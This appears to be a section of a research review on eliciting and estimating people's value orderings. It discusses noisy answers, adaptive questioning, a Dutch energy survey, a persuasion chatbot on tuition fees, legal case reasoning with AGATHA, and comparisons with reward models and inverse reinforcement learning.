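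Ten per cent is a plausible error rate for moral questions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of kidney allocation in which people departed from their own most common answer 10–18% of the time on certain repeated comparisons. The kidney study also suggests that people's answers vary more when they find a comparison difficult. A questioner should therefore expect more errors on the pairs of values the responder finds hardest to rank.

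The 98.8% figure depends on the two answers being independent, which they often aren't. A responder who misreads a question may misread it again, or may remember the first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. If a persistent misreading affects 5% of responders and the overall error rate is still 10%, two matching answers give 94% confidence. Those 5% will keep giving the wrong answer however often the questioner repeats the question.

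Dialogue games make this problem worse. In the persuasion game, a declared preference binds the player, so a second answer that agrees with the first may only show that the player is following the rules. The first question may also change what the responder thinks. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) notes that just asking people to reflect on their values can change the priorities they report. Using two different disputes between equality and enterprise, some time apart, would give better evidence than asking the same question twice.

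### When "no" is not about values

A responder who answers carefully and consistently can still mislead the questioner, because a verdict may reflect a doubt about the facts. This is true of the listener who rejects the tax rise without ranking equality low. Likewise, someone who ranks enterprise first may say "yes" to the tax rise because they doubt that it would discourage enterprise. Others may not regard the effect on enterprise as an objection, or may support the tax for a reason the questioner has not considered, such as paying for hospitals. Kaci and van der Torre allow one argument to promote several values, so the value the questioner assigns to an argument may not be the one that persuades the responder.

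Lisowski and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on the arguments and their values, but they call this assumption restrictive because people in a dispute often disagree about both. Suppose such disagreements reverse the verdicts of one responder in five, whatever their ranking, and there are no other errors. If two rankings start out equally likely, one answer gives 80% confidence in the ranking it supports. Asking the same responder again leaves it at 80%, because a disagreement that reversed the first answer would also reverse the second.

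Before asking for a verdict on the tax rise, the questioner could ask whether it would reduce inequality and whether it would discourage enterprise. If the responder agrees to both, the verdict is better evidence of their values. Bench-Capon and colleagues note that critical questions about a proposed action can take the form of further arguments. The questioner can therefore add a factual doubt to the framework as an argument with the value "truth". Asking "Which part of the argument do you reject?" as a follow-up may reveal a disagreement about an attack or a label.

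These preliminary questions may reveal nothing directly about the ordering, so a method that considers only the next answer will tend to avoid them. In a robotics study, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) simulated people comparing the effects of different settings on an assistive robot. The robot had to learn both what each person wanted and how each setting would affect that person. Choosing trials to reduce both uncertainties revealed preferences more efficiently than choosing the trial that seemed most informative about preferences alone. A questioner who doesn't know how a responder interprets an argument faces a similar problem, although the simulation did not involve arguments or real people.

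### When random questions do as well or better

Adaptive questioning, or active learning, uses earlier answers to choose the next question. Keswani and colleagues tested whether it still works when moral preferences violate three common assumptions: that preferences stay stable regardless of the sequence of questions, that the questioner's model can represent them, and that answers contain little noise.

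The researchers simulated people who choose between two cases, such as two patients who need the same kidney. Most of them gave each feature of a case a weight and chose the case with the higher weighted total. Each set-up had 50 simulated people, 3 to 15 features and 5 to 50 comparisons. The researchers then measured how well the learned weights predicted choices in 1,000 new comparisons.

Keswani and colleagues compared random questions with two adaptive methods. One asks about the pair of cases that the current model is least able to separate. The other, a Bayesian method, chooses the pair with the highest expected information, calculated as the same difference of uncertainties as above. According to the extended version of their paper, both adaptive methods beat random questions in every case when all three assumptions hold.

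The adaptive methods failed most clearly when preferences changed. In one scenario, the simulated person first weighed every feature and later considered only the most important one. With five features and a change after 10 questions, the Bayesian method overtook random questioning within another 10 questions on average. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods did about as well as random questions or worse for the rest of the 50 comparisons. They recovered worst when the person switched to an entirely new set of weights. Smaller changes did less harm. When the person narrowed their attention to the four most important features instead of one, both methods recovered well and beat random questions.

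Keswani and colleagues attribute the failures to the methods' reliance on earlier answers. A questioner inferring a value ordering could have the same problem. After several answers that rank equality above enterprise, an adaptive questioner treats the pair as settled and asks about other pairs. If the responder then changes their mind, the questioner may not notice for a long time, whereas random questions would sometimes return to the pair.

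Adaptive questions also lost much of their advantage when the questioner assumed the wrong kind of model. Some simulated people followed if-then rules, such as giving priority to patients over 50, while the questioner assumed they used a weighted total of the features. With few features, the adaptive methods did about as well as random questions or worse. With many features, the Bayesian method did marginally better than random questions after 30 comparisons. The advantage also shrank as the simulated people relied on more features that the questioner could not observe.

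A value ordering may be the wrong kind of model too. Someone may accept a small loss of enterprise for a large gain in equality but refuse a large loss for a small gain. No fixed ranking of the two values describes this person, and an adaptive questioner who assumes a fixed ranking may stop asking before discovering this.

If people know what they prefer but sometimes choose wrongly, the Bayesian method beats random questions even at high levels of noise, but adaptive questioning has almost no advantage when the weights themselves vary from one question to the next. The error model above, with its constant 10% error rate, is closer to the first case, so it may be too optimistic for people whose preferences fluctuate.

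A simulation outside ethics also shows the danger of concentrating on informative questions. In *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025), methods that gave much more weight to informative queries than to representative ones did worse than random selection when the model's form did not fit the data.

Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring some early answers, giving recent ones more weight, or allowing for more kinds of preference from the start. A questioner who doesn't know which assumption will fail could also include some random questions. All the results come from simulated people and concern preferences between actions, not rankings of values. Keswani and colleagues cite work suggesting that people's values are generally stable but that people apply them inconsistently. This is only partly reassuring, because the methods in this report infer the ranking from particular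 verdicts, where the inconsistency appears.

### Recent adaptive questionnaires

Knowing how preferences vary across a population may help more than choosing the questions well. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that asks simulated users how they want an AI assistant to answer, for example in how much detail. The system first learned from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. This knowledge produced most of the improvement, and choosing questions adaptively cut about one more question per conversation.

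These preferences were about style, not moral values, but the same approach could apply to value orderings. If half the population held one of the six orderings of three values and the rest were split evenly among the other five, the initial uncertainty would fall from 2.58 bits to 2.16. However, a questioner who relies on these starting odds needs more evidence to recognise an unusual ordering.

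In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) tested adaptive questions about values more directly, using stored answers from 848 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey. VISTA represents each person by 32 numbers that it estimates from their answers. At each step, it selects the question that should most improve its predictions of the person's other answers. It stops when the expected improvement from the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of the expected improvement from the first.

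On average, VISTA stopped after about 8 of 131 questions and achieved 94% of the improvement in accuracy that a person's full set of answers would give. A standard adaptive test achieved at most 42% with its own stopping rules. The difference between the two was only 1.65 percentage points of accuracy, which suggests that the full set of answers improved accuracy by only about three points. The standard test also places each person on a single scale, which is a poor way to represent views on subjects as different as religion and economics. On a second survey, of opinions and beliefs about the world, the two methods did not differ by a statistically significant amount when they stopped.

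The systems in the comparison differed in how they predicted answers as well as in how they chose questions, so the results don't show how much the choice of questions contributed. VISTA predicts survey answers without producing a ranking of values, and two people with similar predicted answers might give different reasons for them. The respondents had completed the survey beforehand, so the order of VISTA's questions could not affect their answers, though it might in a real conversation.

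## Estimating orderings from real choices, reasons and decisions

Most people will never give a verdict on every argument in a framework, so researchers have tried to estimate value rankings, or something close to them, from other evidence. This includes votes, budget allocations, explanations of a sentence or two, arguments with chatbots and published court decisions.

### Choices and written reasons in an energy survey

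In April and May 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked citizens what they found important for its future energy policy. Each of 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policy options and could write a reason for each option they supported. Of these, 876 people wrote 3,229 reasons. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025), Liscio, Siebert and colleagues used these answers to estimate how each person ranked five values. In the hybrid participatory systems they envision, people make and explain choices while software estimates their values and asks them about apparent contradictions.

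Four annotators had already marked the values mentioned in each reason. The researchers kept the five most common values and linked a value to an option if at least 20 of the reasons for that option mentioned it:

| Value | Municipality leads | Residents act | Market decides | A few large sites | Energy storage | Major supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
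| Nature and landscape | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Leadership | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Cooperation | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Self-determination | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |

They then compared five methods:

- **C** uses choices alone. It adds up the points a person gave to the options linked to each value, and ranks the values by their totals.
- **M** uses motivations alone, meaning the written reasons. It counts how often the person mentions each value.
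- **TB** uses motivations to break ties. If two values tie and the person mentions only one of them, that one ranks higher.
- **MC** lets motivations override choices. If a person supports an option by mentioning one value, but an unmentioned value currently ranks higher, the method deletes the link between the unmentioned value and that option and recalculates the totals.
- **MO** compares the motivations for different options. Suppose someone mentions leadership in support of "municipality leads" and self-determination in support of "residents act". The table links both values to both options, so the method deletes the link between each option and the value that the person did not mention for it.

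A combined method applies MO, MC and TB in that order. Suppose someone gives all 100 points to energy storage and explains that residents should work together. Based on the choice alone, cost-effectiveness, nature and self-determination tie at 100 points, while leadership and cooperation get none. MC deletes all three links, which leaves every value at zero. TB then puts cooperation first because it is the only value the person mentioned.

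The methods give priority to reasons because Liscio and colleagues follow the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something involves treating considerations about it as reasons for acting. If so, the values behind a deliberate choice should appear in the person's explanation of it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues instead that intuition drives moral choices. Liscio and colleagues set this aside because they want to support deliberation, not to model how individuals reach moral decisions. But if Haidt is right about the people in this survey, some of their reasons may be explanations they came up with after choosing.

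Some reasons may also just restate the option they support. About 76% of mentions of leadership come from reasons given for the option in which the municipality takes the lead, and 78% of mentions of self-determination come from reasons given for the option in which residents act for themselves.

### How well the estimates matched human judgement

Two evaluators who already knew the survey read participants' choices and reasons without seeing the software's estimates. For each participant, they compared up to four pairs of values. They could rank one value higher, call the two equal or say they did not know. The researchers drew the pairs at random from rankings on which the methods differed.

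The evaluators made 1,047 comparisons and answered "I do not know" in 281 of them. Both evaluators gave a definite answer about the same person and pair in 269 cases, and they agreed in 122 (45%). Their kappa score, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.247.

On the 122 comparisons where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as method C did, so method C matched them in at most 38% of these cases. MC and M also did well, while MO did slightly worse than C.

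However, method C was a weak baseline. Liscio and colleagues note that it always ranks cost-effectiveness first or joint first, because the table links that value to every option. The table also links cooperation to every option linked to leadership, and nature to every option linked to self-determination, so no division of points can put leadership above cooperation or self-determination above nature. Method C can produce only five of the 120 complete orderings of the five values.

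The more informative comparison is with method M, which does not use the points but matched the evaluators nearly as often as the combined method did. Almost all the gain therefore came from using the reasons, which the evaluators had also read.

The choice of method also affects what a council would conclude about its citizens. Averaged over all participants, leadership ranks last or joint last under method C and first under method M.

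### Choosing whom to question

When a person's choices and reasons point to different rankings, the software may have misread the reasons or the person may be inconsistent. Liscio and colleagues propose that the software ask the people whose two rankings are furthest apart whether it identified the values in their reasons correctly. Their distance measure adds 2 for each pair of values that the rankings put in opposite orders, and 1 for each pair that only one ranking ties.

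The researchers simulated this step using the annotators' labels in place of participants' answers. They first trained a Dutch language model to recognise values in the reasons given by 10% of the available participants, then gave it the correct labels for about 39 more participants in each of five rounds. Choosing the participants with the greatest distance produced no better labels or rankings than choosing at random. Random selection was also hard to outperform in some simulations of adaptive questioning.

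The measure tended to select people who had written few reasons. If a person's reasons mention none of the five values, method M ranks all five values equally. That ranking is at a distance of 10 from any complete ranking, above the survey average of 8, even though the person has contradicted nothing. A better measure might count only reversed pairs, so that the system questions people who have been inconsistent rather than people who have said little.

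### Chatbots that take account of concerns

A persuader can use an estimated ranking without showing it to the other person. Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, built a chatbot that argues about the £9,000 annual tuition fee that most British universities charged. The chatbot chooses arguments by predicting what the user believes and which concerns matter most to them. A concern is something the person wants to maintain or bring about, such as good education or student well-being.

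The researchers wrote 146 arguments and split them into 13 groups. For each group, 80 people rated how much they agreed with each argument. The chatbot represents the answers as a probability distribution, which can have several peaks if the population is divided. During a dialogue, the chatbot lowers its estimate of the user's belief in an argument if the user believes a counterargument to it. If the user's initial belief is 0.8 and their belief in the counterargument is 0.6, the estimate falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32. The estimate rises again if the chatbot answers the counterargument successfully.

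For each argument, at least 40 other people per group chose between one and three concerns from a fixed list. A further 110 people ranked all the concerns. On average, they put education first, student well-being second and government finances last. They also took a short personality test and gave details such as their age and whether they were students. For each pair of concerns, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict from this information what proportion of similar people would rank one above the other. The chatbot could then predict a new user's preferences without asking them to rank the concerns.

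Before each reply, the chatbot simulates 1,000 ways in which the dialogue might continue, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It gives each simulated dialogue a score:

reward = concern score × predicted belief in the chatbot's conclusion.

The concern score is high when similar people rank the concerns of the arguments the chatbot used above those of the arguments it could have used instead. Suppose the chatbot can reply with an argument about education or one about government finances, and 80% of similar people rank education higher. The education argument then has a concern score of 0.8, and the finance argument has a score of 0.2. If the user's predicted belief in the conclusion is 0.5 after the education argument and 0.9 after the finance argument, multiplying each belief by its concern score gives rewards of 0.40 and 0.18. The chatbot therefore uses the education argument,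 despite its lower predicted belief.

In the trial, 126 people talked to this advanced chatbot and 119 to a baseline that chose its counterarguments at random. Each chatbot argued against the user's initial opinion, and users chose their replies from a menu. Before and after the dialogue, they marked their opinion on a scale from −3 to 3. The average movement towards the chatbot's conclusion was small in both groups:

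| Chatbot's conclusion | Advanced chatbot | Baseline chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the fees | 0.146 (100 users) | 0.094 (94 users) |
| Abolish the fees | 0.224 (26 users) | 0.309 (25 users) |
| All users | 0.162 (126 users) | 0.139 (119 users) |

About 52% of the advanced chatbot's users moved towards its conclusion, compared with 49% for the baseline. With samples of this size, the margin of error on that difference is about 12 percentage points.

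Hadoux and colleagues conclude that the advanced chatbot was better because the change in its users' opinions was statistically significant (p = 0.018) and the change for the baseline was not (p = 0.84). But they did not test whether the two changes differed. Their tests also appear to count movement towards keeping the fees as positive, even for users whom the chatbots urged to abolish them. The published test statistics for those users are negative, although these users moved towards abolition on average. In the tests on all users, successful persuasion to abolish the fees would therefore cancel out successful persuasion to keep them.

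This problem does not affect the separate results for users the chatbots urged to keep the fees. Their change was significant for the advanced chatbot (p = 0.004) but not for the baseline (p = 0.16). Even here, the averages differ by only 0.05 on a scale six points wide.

The trial also can't show that knowing people's concerns helped, because the advanced chatbot both used predictions about beliefs and was better at answering everything the user said. It left an available reply unused in about 2% of dialogues, compared with 19% for the baseline. In dialogues where the chatbot answered every argument, the baseline's users moved further on average (0.203 compared with 0.165). An earlier study with 100 participants, which Hadoux and colleagues mention, gives more direct evidence that concerns matter. In that study, choosing arguments by concern alone was more persuasive than choosing them at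 random.

In Dung's framework, a chatbot that has answered every counterargument has won, and its conclusion belongs to the preferred extension. Yet only 56% of the advanced chatbot's users whose counterarguments were all answered moved towards that conclusion at all. In a VAF, the other users' values could have blocked some of the chatbot's attacks, which would explain why they didn't move, but the trial did not measure their values. Hadoux and colleagues remark that nobody had evaluated VAFs empirically.

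### How far concerns match values

Concerns and values both explain why the same argument matters more to one person than to another, and Hadoux and colleagues describe them as related. But an argument in a VAF *promotes* its value, whereas a concern label means only that the argument affects the concern in some way. Arguments for and against tuition fees may both affect student finances, so someone who ranks that concern first might support either side.

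Some of the concerns are also topics more than goods. "University management", for example, covers university finances, competition and investment. A person who ranks it highly may find the subject important without favouring any particular result.

A value ordering determines which attacks succeed, whereas a concern ranking only affects which argument the chatbot presents, and the user can reject that argument for any reason. Accurately predicting someone's concerns may therefore reveal what they want to talk about, but not how they would resolve a conflict between equality and enterprise.

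### Whether people see the same value in an argument

Every method that infers a value ordering from accepted arguments depends on the value labels. *Argument Harvesting Using Chatbots* (Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues, 2018) tested how consistently people assign these labels. Its chatbot asked women who exercised for less than 150 minutes a week why they did not do more. It then asked each woman what she would advise a friend with the same problem, and why she did not follow that advice herself. The last question, like those in an examination dialogue, makes a person defend a position she might otherwise leave unexplained.

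In the first round, 110 women gave reasons and chose the value they most associated with each one. The researchers kept the eight most common values: responsibility, family, productivity, dignity, wealth, comfort, relaxation and fun. In the second round, 60 other women gave 120 reasons without choosing values. New participants (20 students, 20 mothers and 20 women without children) then labelled the reasons given by their own group.

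On average, 65.9% of labellers chose the most popular value for a given reason. This figure overstates how much they agreed. If 66% of labellers choose one value and the rest choose others, two labellers picked at random will choose the same value only about 43–55% of the time.

Agreement rose to 83% when the researchers merged comfort, relaxation and fun into one value, and family, productivity and responsibility into another. They did this because people seemed to use some of the names interchangeably. Mothers equated responsibility with family, while students equated it with productivity. Merging the labels makes them more reliable but less useful for finding an ordering, because a questioner can no longer find out whether someone ranks family above productivity, a choice many people have to make.

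The difference between mothers and students also conflicts with the assumption that everyone gives an argument the same value label. If a student and a mother both accept an argument labelled "responsibility", they may have different priorities despite having the same inferred ranking.

The labellers agreed with each other about other people's reasons, but the study did not check whether they were right about the speaker, because the women who gave those reasons had never said which value they had in mind. The researchers came closer to testing this with a classifier trained on the labels that women in the first round had given their own reasons. It predicted the labellers' most popular choice for 49% of the second-round reasons using the eight values, and for 77% using the merged ones. Some of the errors may reflect differences between speakers and observers, but others probably arose because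 the classifier had few training examples.

A correct label can still be weak evidence of how someone ranks their values. Suppose a mother rejects the advice to go to the gym because she has to look after her children. Family is a reasonable label for her argument, but she may value her health just as highly and have no childcare. Chalaguine and colleagues suggest replying that she could take the children swimming. If she agrees, family and health conflict less for her than they first seemed to.

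### Courts as audiences

A court can be an audience too, since its decisions show which arguments it accepts. *Persuasion and Value in Legal Argument* (Bench-Capon, Atkinson and Chorley) uses VAFs to model a body of case law. *AGATHA* (Chorley and Bench-Capon, 2006) describes a program that automatically constructs theories of past decisions, including the value preferences that might explain them.

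AGATHA represents a case as a set of factors, such as "the plaintiff owned the land". Each factor favours one side and promotes a value. If a court decides for the plaintiff, the program infers that the plaintiff's factors outweighed the defendant's, and that the corresponding values did too. It builds its theory by simulating a dispute about one case, called the seed case. The two sides take turns to make one of five moves:

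- **Analogise:** Cite a past case with the desired outcome that shares factors with the seed case.
- **Counter:** Cite a case with the opposite outcome that matches the seed case at least as well.
- **Distinguish with a case:** Point out that the last case cited had additional factors that helped its winner, and cite another case for one's own side.
- **Distinguish with an arbitrary preference:** Distinguish the last case in the same way, but then simply assert that one's own factors matter more.
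- **Distinguish the problem:** Take all the factors in the seed case and claim that the values on one's own side matter more.

Chorley and Bench-Capon illustrate the moves with three old cases about wild animals. In *Pierson v Post*, the plaintiff was hunting a fox on open land when the defendant killed and took it. The plaintiff lost because he had never possessed the fox. In *Keeble v Hickeringill*, the plaintiff earned his living by luring ducks to his own pond and shooting them. He won against a neighbour who had scared the ducks off out of malice. In *Young v Hitchens*, both parties were commercial fishermen. The defendant caught the fish while the plaintiff was closing his nets, and the defendant won.

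The program takes *Young* as the seed case and uses three values: reducing litigation, protecting property and encouraging productive work. The defendant's side cites *Pierson* because the plaintiffs in both cases lacked possession of the animals. The plaintiff's side counters with *Keeble*, in which a plaintiff who was earning a living won without possession. This suggests that encouraging productive work ranks above reducing litigation.

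The defendant's side can now answer in two ways. It can point out that Keeble also owned the land. Productive work and property together then outweigh reducing litigation, which in turn outweighs productive work alone. Or it can point out that the defendant in *Young* was earning a living too. Productive work then outweighs reducing litigation, but it favours both sides in *Young*, so the lack of possession decides the case.

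Both theories explain all three decisions, but they rank productive work and reducing litigation in opposite orders. A new case could distinguish them. If a professional hunter on open land lost an animal to someone hunting for sport, the first theory would favour the defendant and the second the plaintiff.

### How accurately AGATHA explains decisions

Chorley and Bench-Capon tested the program on 33 American trade-secret cases, using 26 factors and five values. In most experiments, the seed was a dispute between a restaurant owner called Mason and the distiller Jack Daniel's, which had used Mason's cocktail recipe in a sales campaign.

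The number of possible theories grows quickly with the number of precedents. The program generated 106 theories from four precedents chosen by hand and 2,855 from eight, so it has to search selectively to use all the cases. A second program scores each theory by its simplicity, the number of cases it explains and its position in the dispute. One version of the search, adapted from the standard A* algorithm, follows the moves that lead to the most promising theories, whichever side they favour. In an adversarial version, each side looks three moves ahead and tries to leave its opponent with weak replies.

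| Search | Precedents available | Theories generated | Most cases explained, out of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 4 | 106 | 28 |
| Exhaustive | 8 | 2,855 | 31 |
| Based on A* | All | 2,427 | 31 |
| Adversarial | All | 779 | 31 |

Explaining 31 of the 33 cases is an accuracy of 94%. Chorley and Bench-Capon compare this with the program IBP, which had achieved 91.4% in a study of 187 cases. The comparison favors AGATHA, because AGATHA could cite the same cases on which it was scored, and its search selected theories partly for explaining them. Even the result with four precedents is not an independent test, because it is the best score among 106 theories, and the 33 cases include those used to build the theories.

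The results also depend on the seed case. The program did well with cases that had several factors on each side, but a one-sided case ends the dispute before either party has to refine its theory. With *Ferranti*, which had one factor for the plaintiff and four for the defendant, the program's best theory explained only 8 cases, or 24 once the program added the factors that the dispute had not used.

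The accuracy figures provide little evidence about the value preferences in particular. Most of the theories' preferences are between sets of factors and come directly from the decisions. The program adds value preferences to explain these factor preferences, and the experiments never test whether the value preferences could predict a decision on their own. The value preferences also compare sets of values, such as property and productive work together against reducing litigation, so they may not reduce to a ranking of single values. In one experiment, the A* search produced a theory that explained 31 cases but predicted a win for Jack Daniel's, although the court had decided for Mason.

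### What counts as a correct estimate

None of these studies compared an estimate with a ranking obtained independently from the same person, which would be the most direct test. Hadoux and colleagues could have done this for concerns, which 110 people had ranked, by using the decision trees to predict the rankings of people left out of training. They used this kind of check only to choose the size of the trees and did not report the trees' accuracy.

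An estimate can match the Dutch evaluators' judgment and still be wrong. A participant who supports the cheapest option to save money might write that it protects the landscape. The evaluators and the software would both rank nature higher than the participant does, and the study would count this as a success. Evaluators who read the same explanation as the software cannot correct for it when it is misleading.

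Persuasion is an even less direct measure of a user's value ordering. A chatbot with a completely wrong model of the user's concerns may still persuade them because it answers more of their objections, and one with the right model may fail because its arguments are poor or the user doubts its facts.

Predicting decisions is a better test if the decisions are new and the rival orderings predict different outcomes. The case of the professional hunter meets both conditions. In the energy survey, researchers could offer participants a choice between a cheap scheme run by a company and a more expensive one run by neighbours, and see whether the estimated order of cost-effectiveness and cooperation predicts what each person chooses. They should also compare the result with that of simply assuming everyone has the most common ranking. Most people in the tuition-fee study may well rank education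 above government finances, so a method could predict that preference correctly without learning anything about the individual.

Liscio and colleagues think consulting the participants themselves would be the most effective check. A participant could immediately correct a misread explanation, which no evaluator can do reliably. But someone who had no ranking beforehand may accept the software's estimate because it sounds reasonable, in which case they would be adopting a ranking rather than confirming one. Researchers could reduce this problem by recording the new choices before showing anyone an estimate, and by mixing in some deliberately wrong estimates. If participants endorsed the wrong estimates about as often as the software's, their agreement would be very weak evidence.

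## Comparison with preference elicitation in value learning

Researchers in value learning try to build an AI system's objective from evidence about what people want, but they rarely ask anyone to defend an argument. They usually represent what a person wants as a reward, a number that increases with how much the person wants an outcome. They estimate these numbers from choices, behaviour or conversation.

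### Rewards from pairwise choices

The most common method shows people two options at a time and asks which they prefer. It then fits a reward R to the answers with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

The model predicts that the person will choose A half the time if A and B have the same reward, 73% of the time if A's reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3. Training adjusts R, usually a neural network, to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Developers who train chatbots on human feedback commonly use this model.

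The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same number, such as 10, to every reward doesn't change the result. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) proves that this shift is the only ambiguity left in the rewards of the compared options, provided that the comparisons link all those options and each comparison includes the exact strength of the preference.

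People usually only pick an option, so the model has to infer the strength of a preference from how consistently they choose. Someone who picks A 73% of the time may have a weak preference and answer carefully, or a strong preference and answer carelessly. If they pick A every time, a larger difference between the rewards always fits better, so its final size depends on when training stops.

### Rewards from behaviour

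Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a person's behaviour, without the use of questions. It assumes that the behaviour is the best, or nearly the best, way to obtain that reward. A typical algorithm starts with a candidate reward, computes how someone pursuing it would behave, and compares the result with how often the person took each action in each situation. It then adjusts the candidate and repeats the process.

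Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. In an example from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, a person can take action *a*, *b* or *c* and always takes *a*. Any reward that ranks *a* first fits this behaviour, including rewards that rank *b* and *c* in opposite orders. If *a* becomes unavailable, those rewards predict different choices. Pairwise choices have an advantage here because a questioner can ask about *b* and *c* directly.

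### Questions in free text

A language model can also interview the user. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) calls this generative active task elicitation. The model asks open questions or invents borderline cases, and uses the conversation to predict the user's judgements on new cases. The answers were often more informative than instructions users wrote unaided or examples they labelled, and users reported that the interview took less effort.

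Free-text interviews let people mention considerations that no researcher listed in advance. But the output is a transcript, and the user can't see how the model will weigh one remark against another. The interview also has no rule that commits users to their earlier answers. If a user says in one answer that fairness matters most and in another that cost does, the model may ask about the conflict or pick one without telling the user.

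### Learning weights on named values

A reward shows how much someone wants an outcome, but not which values make them want it. A group at Rey Juan Carlos University has tried to separate the values from the reward. Their models first learn a *grounding*, which scores every option on every value and is the same for everyone. The models then learn a set of weights for each person or group, called a *value system*. An option's total reward is the weighted sum of its scores.

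Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, applied this to 388 Swiss rail travellers, each of whom had chosen between two routes nine times. The researchers assumed that three values guided these choices: saving time, saving money and comfort. They defined a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains.

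A single set of weights for all the travellers matched 80.7% of their choices and put almost all the weight on comfort. With three groups, the figure rose to 84.5%:

| Group | Average size | Main weights | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | comfort 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | cost 0.89 | 81.6% |

The large comfort group may be partly an artefact. In 28% of the comparisons, neither route was better on both measures of comfort, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues left the comfort label to the model. They suggest that the model may have exploited this freedom. The network that scores comfort also receives each route's price and travel time, so it could have learned to label the cheaper or faster route as more comfortable. Nobody asked the travellers what they meant by comfort or whether they cared about it.

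For comparison, the researchers fitted one ordinary Bradley-Terry reward to everyone's choices, without any named values. It matched about 96% of the choices, but its internal scores agreed with the researchers' definitions of the three values only about half the time or less. All these figures measure fit to the training choices, which a flexible network can overfit. Still, if one shared reward fits better than three groups do, the three groups' fit is no evidence that they have different values.

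Better evidence comes from information that the model did not use. About 23% of travellers in the time group were on business trips, compared with 9% of all travellers, and the cost group contained about twice the average share of shoppers. But these differences may reflect the purpose of the trip more than the traveller's values. The same person might pay for speed on a business trip and look for a cheap ticket at the weekend.

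Two later studies extend the method from single choices to sequences of actions, using only simulated people. One of them, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), shows that a reward can predict people's preferences well and still be a bad objective. The simulated people were firefighters who cared to different degrees about professional practice and saving lives. A reward learned from a fixed set of comparisons matched 91.5% of their preferences in new comparisons. But a system trained to maximise this reward scored up to 45 points below the best available behaviour on the firefighters' true rewards. The largest shortfall was about 0.1 points when the researchers also collected comparisons of the system's own behaviour during training.

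The table compares these methods with argumentation dialogue.

| Method | What the person supplies | Output | Main assumption | Effort for the person | How the person can dispute the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise reward model | Choices between two options | A score for every option | Choices reflect one fixed reward, with random errors | Many quick choices | By making more choices |
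| Inverse reinforcement learning | Ordinary behaviour | A reward that explains the behaviour | The person acts nearly optimally | None | By acting differently |
| Value-system learning | Choices or behaviour, sometimes with a judgement on each value | Weights on named values | Everyone means the same thing by each value | 9 choices in the rail study; at least 300 judgements in the firefighter simulation | By objecting to the weights or the definitions |
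| Free-text interview | Answers in their own words | A transcript that a model interprets | The model understands the answers as the person meant them | A short conversation | By correcting the model in words |
| Argumentation dialogue | Verdicts, reasons and commitments | A value ordering and the arguments it supports | The arguments, attacks and value labels are right | Often few answers, but someone has to build the framework | By challenging an argument, attack, label or preference |

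### When the amounts at stake matter

The largest formal difference concerns trade-offs. In a VAF, an attack fails if the attacked argument's value ranks higher than the attacking argument's, regardless of how much is at stake. With a weighted reward, a large gain in a less important value can outweigh a small loss in a more important one.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of a driver who considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability and has to choose between two routes. The scores are negative because they represent the time and fuel each route uses:

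| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4 |

The driver takes the motorway. The city route is better on the more important value, but its advantage of 0.3 counts for only 0.6 after weighting, less than the 0.8 that the motorway saves in fuel.

A VAF could represent the choice as two arguments that attack each other, one for the city route because it is faster and one for the motorway because it uses less fuel. An audience that ranks efficiency first takes the city route, so the VAF and the weighted reward lead to different routes. A questioner who saw the driver take the motorway would infer that sustainability ranks first.

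Suppose that on another trip the city route saves 0.5 in time, while the motorway still saves 0.8 in fuel. The time saving counts for 1.0 after weighting, so the driver takes the city route. The questioner would infer the opposite ordering and might accuse the driver of inconsistency, although the driver applied the same weights both times.

A weighted reward can reproduce a strict ranking as long as each value can change only by a limited amount. If two values can each change by at most 10 units, and only in whole units, weights of 11 on the first and 1 on the second always give priority to the first. With three values, weights of 121, 11 and 1 have the same effect. But if the second value changes by 12 units, that change outweighs a one-unit change in the first.

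This matters for someone who treats one value as a constraint and would not give it up for any amount of another. A reward function fitted to that person's everyday choices would match all of them but might still recommend breaking the constraint when the stakes are unusually high. A strict ranking would avoid this mistake, but it would wrongly rule out trade-offs for people who accept them, as most people probably do with time, money and comfort.

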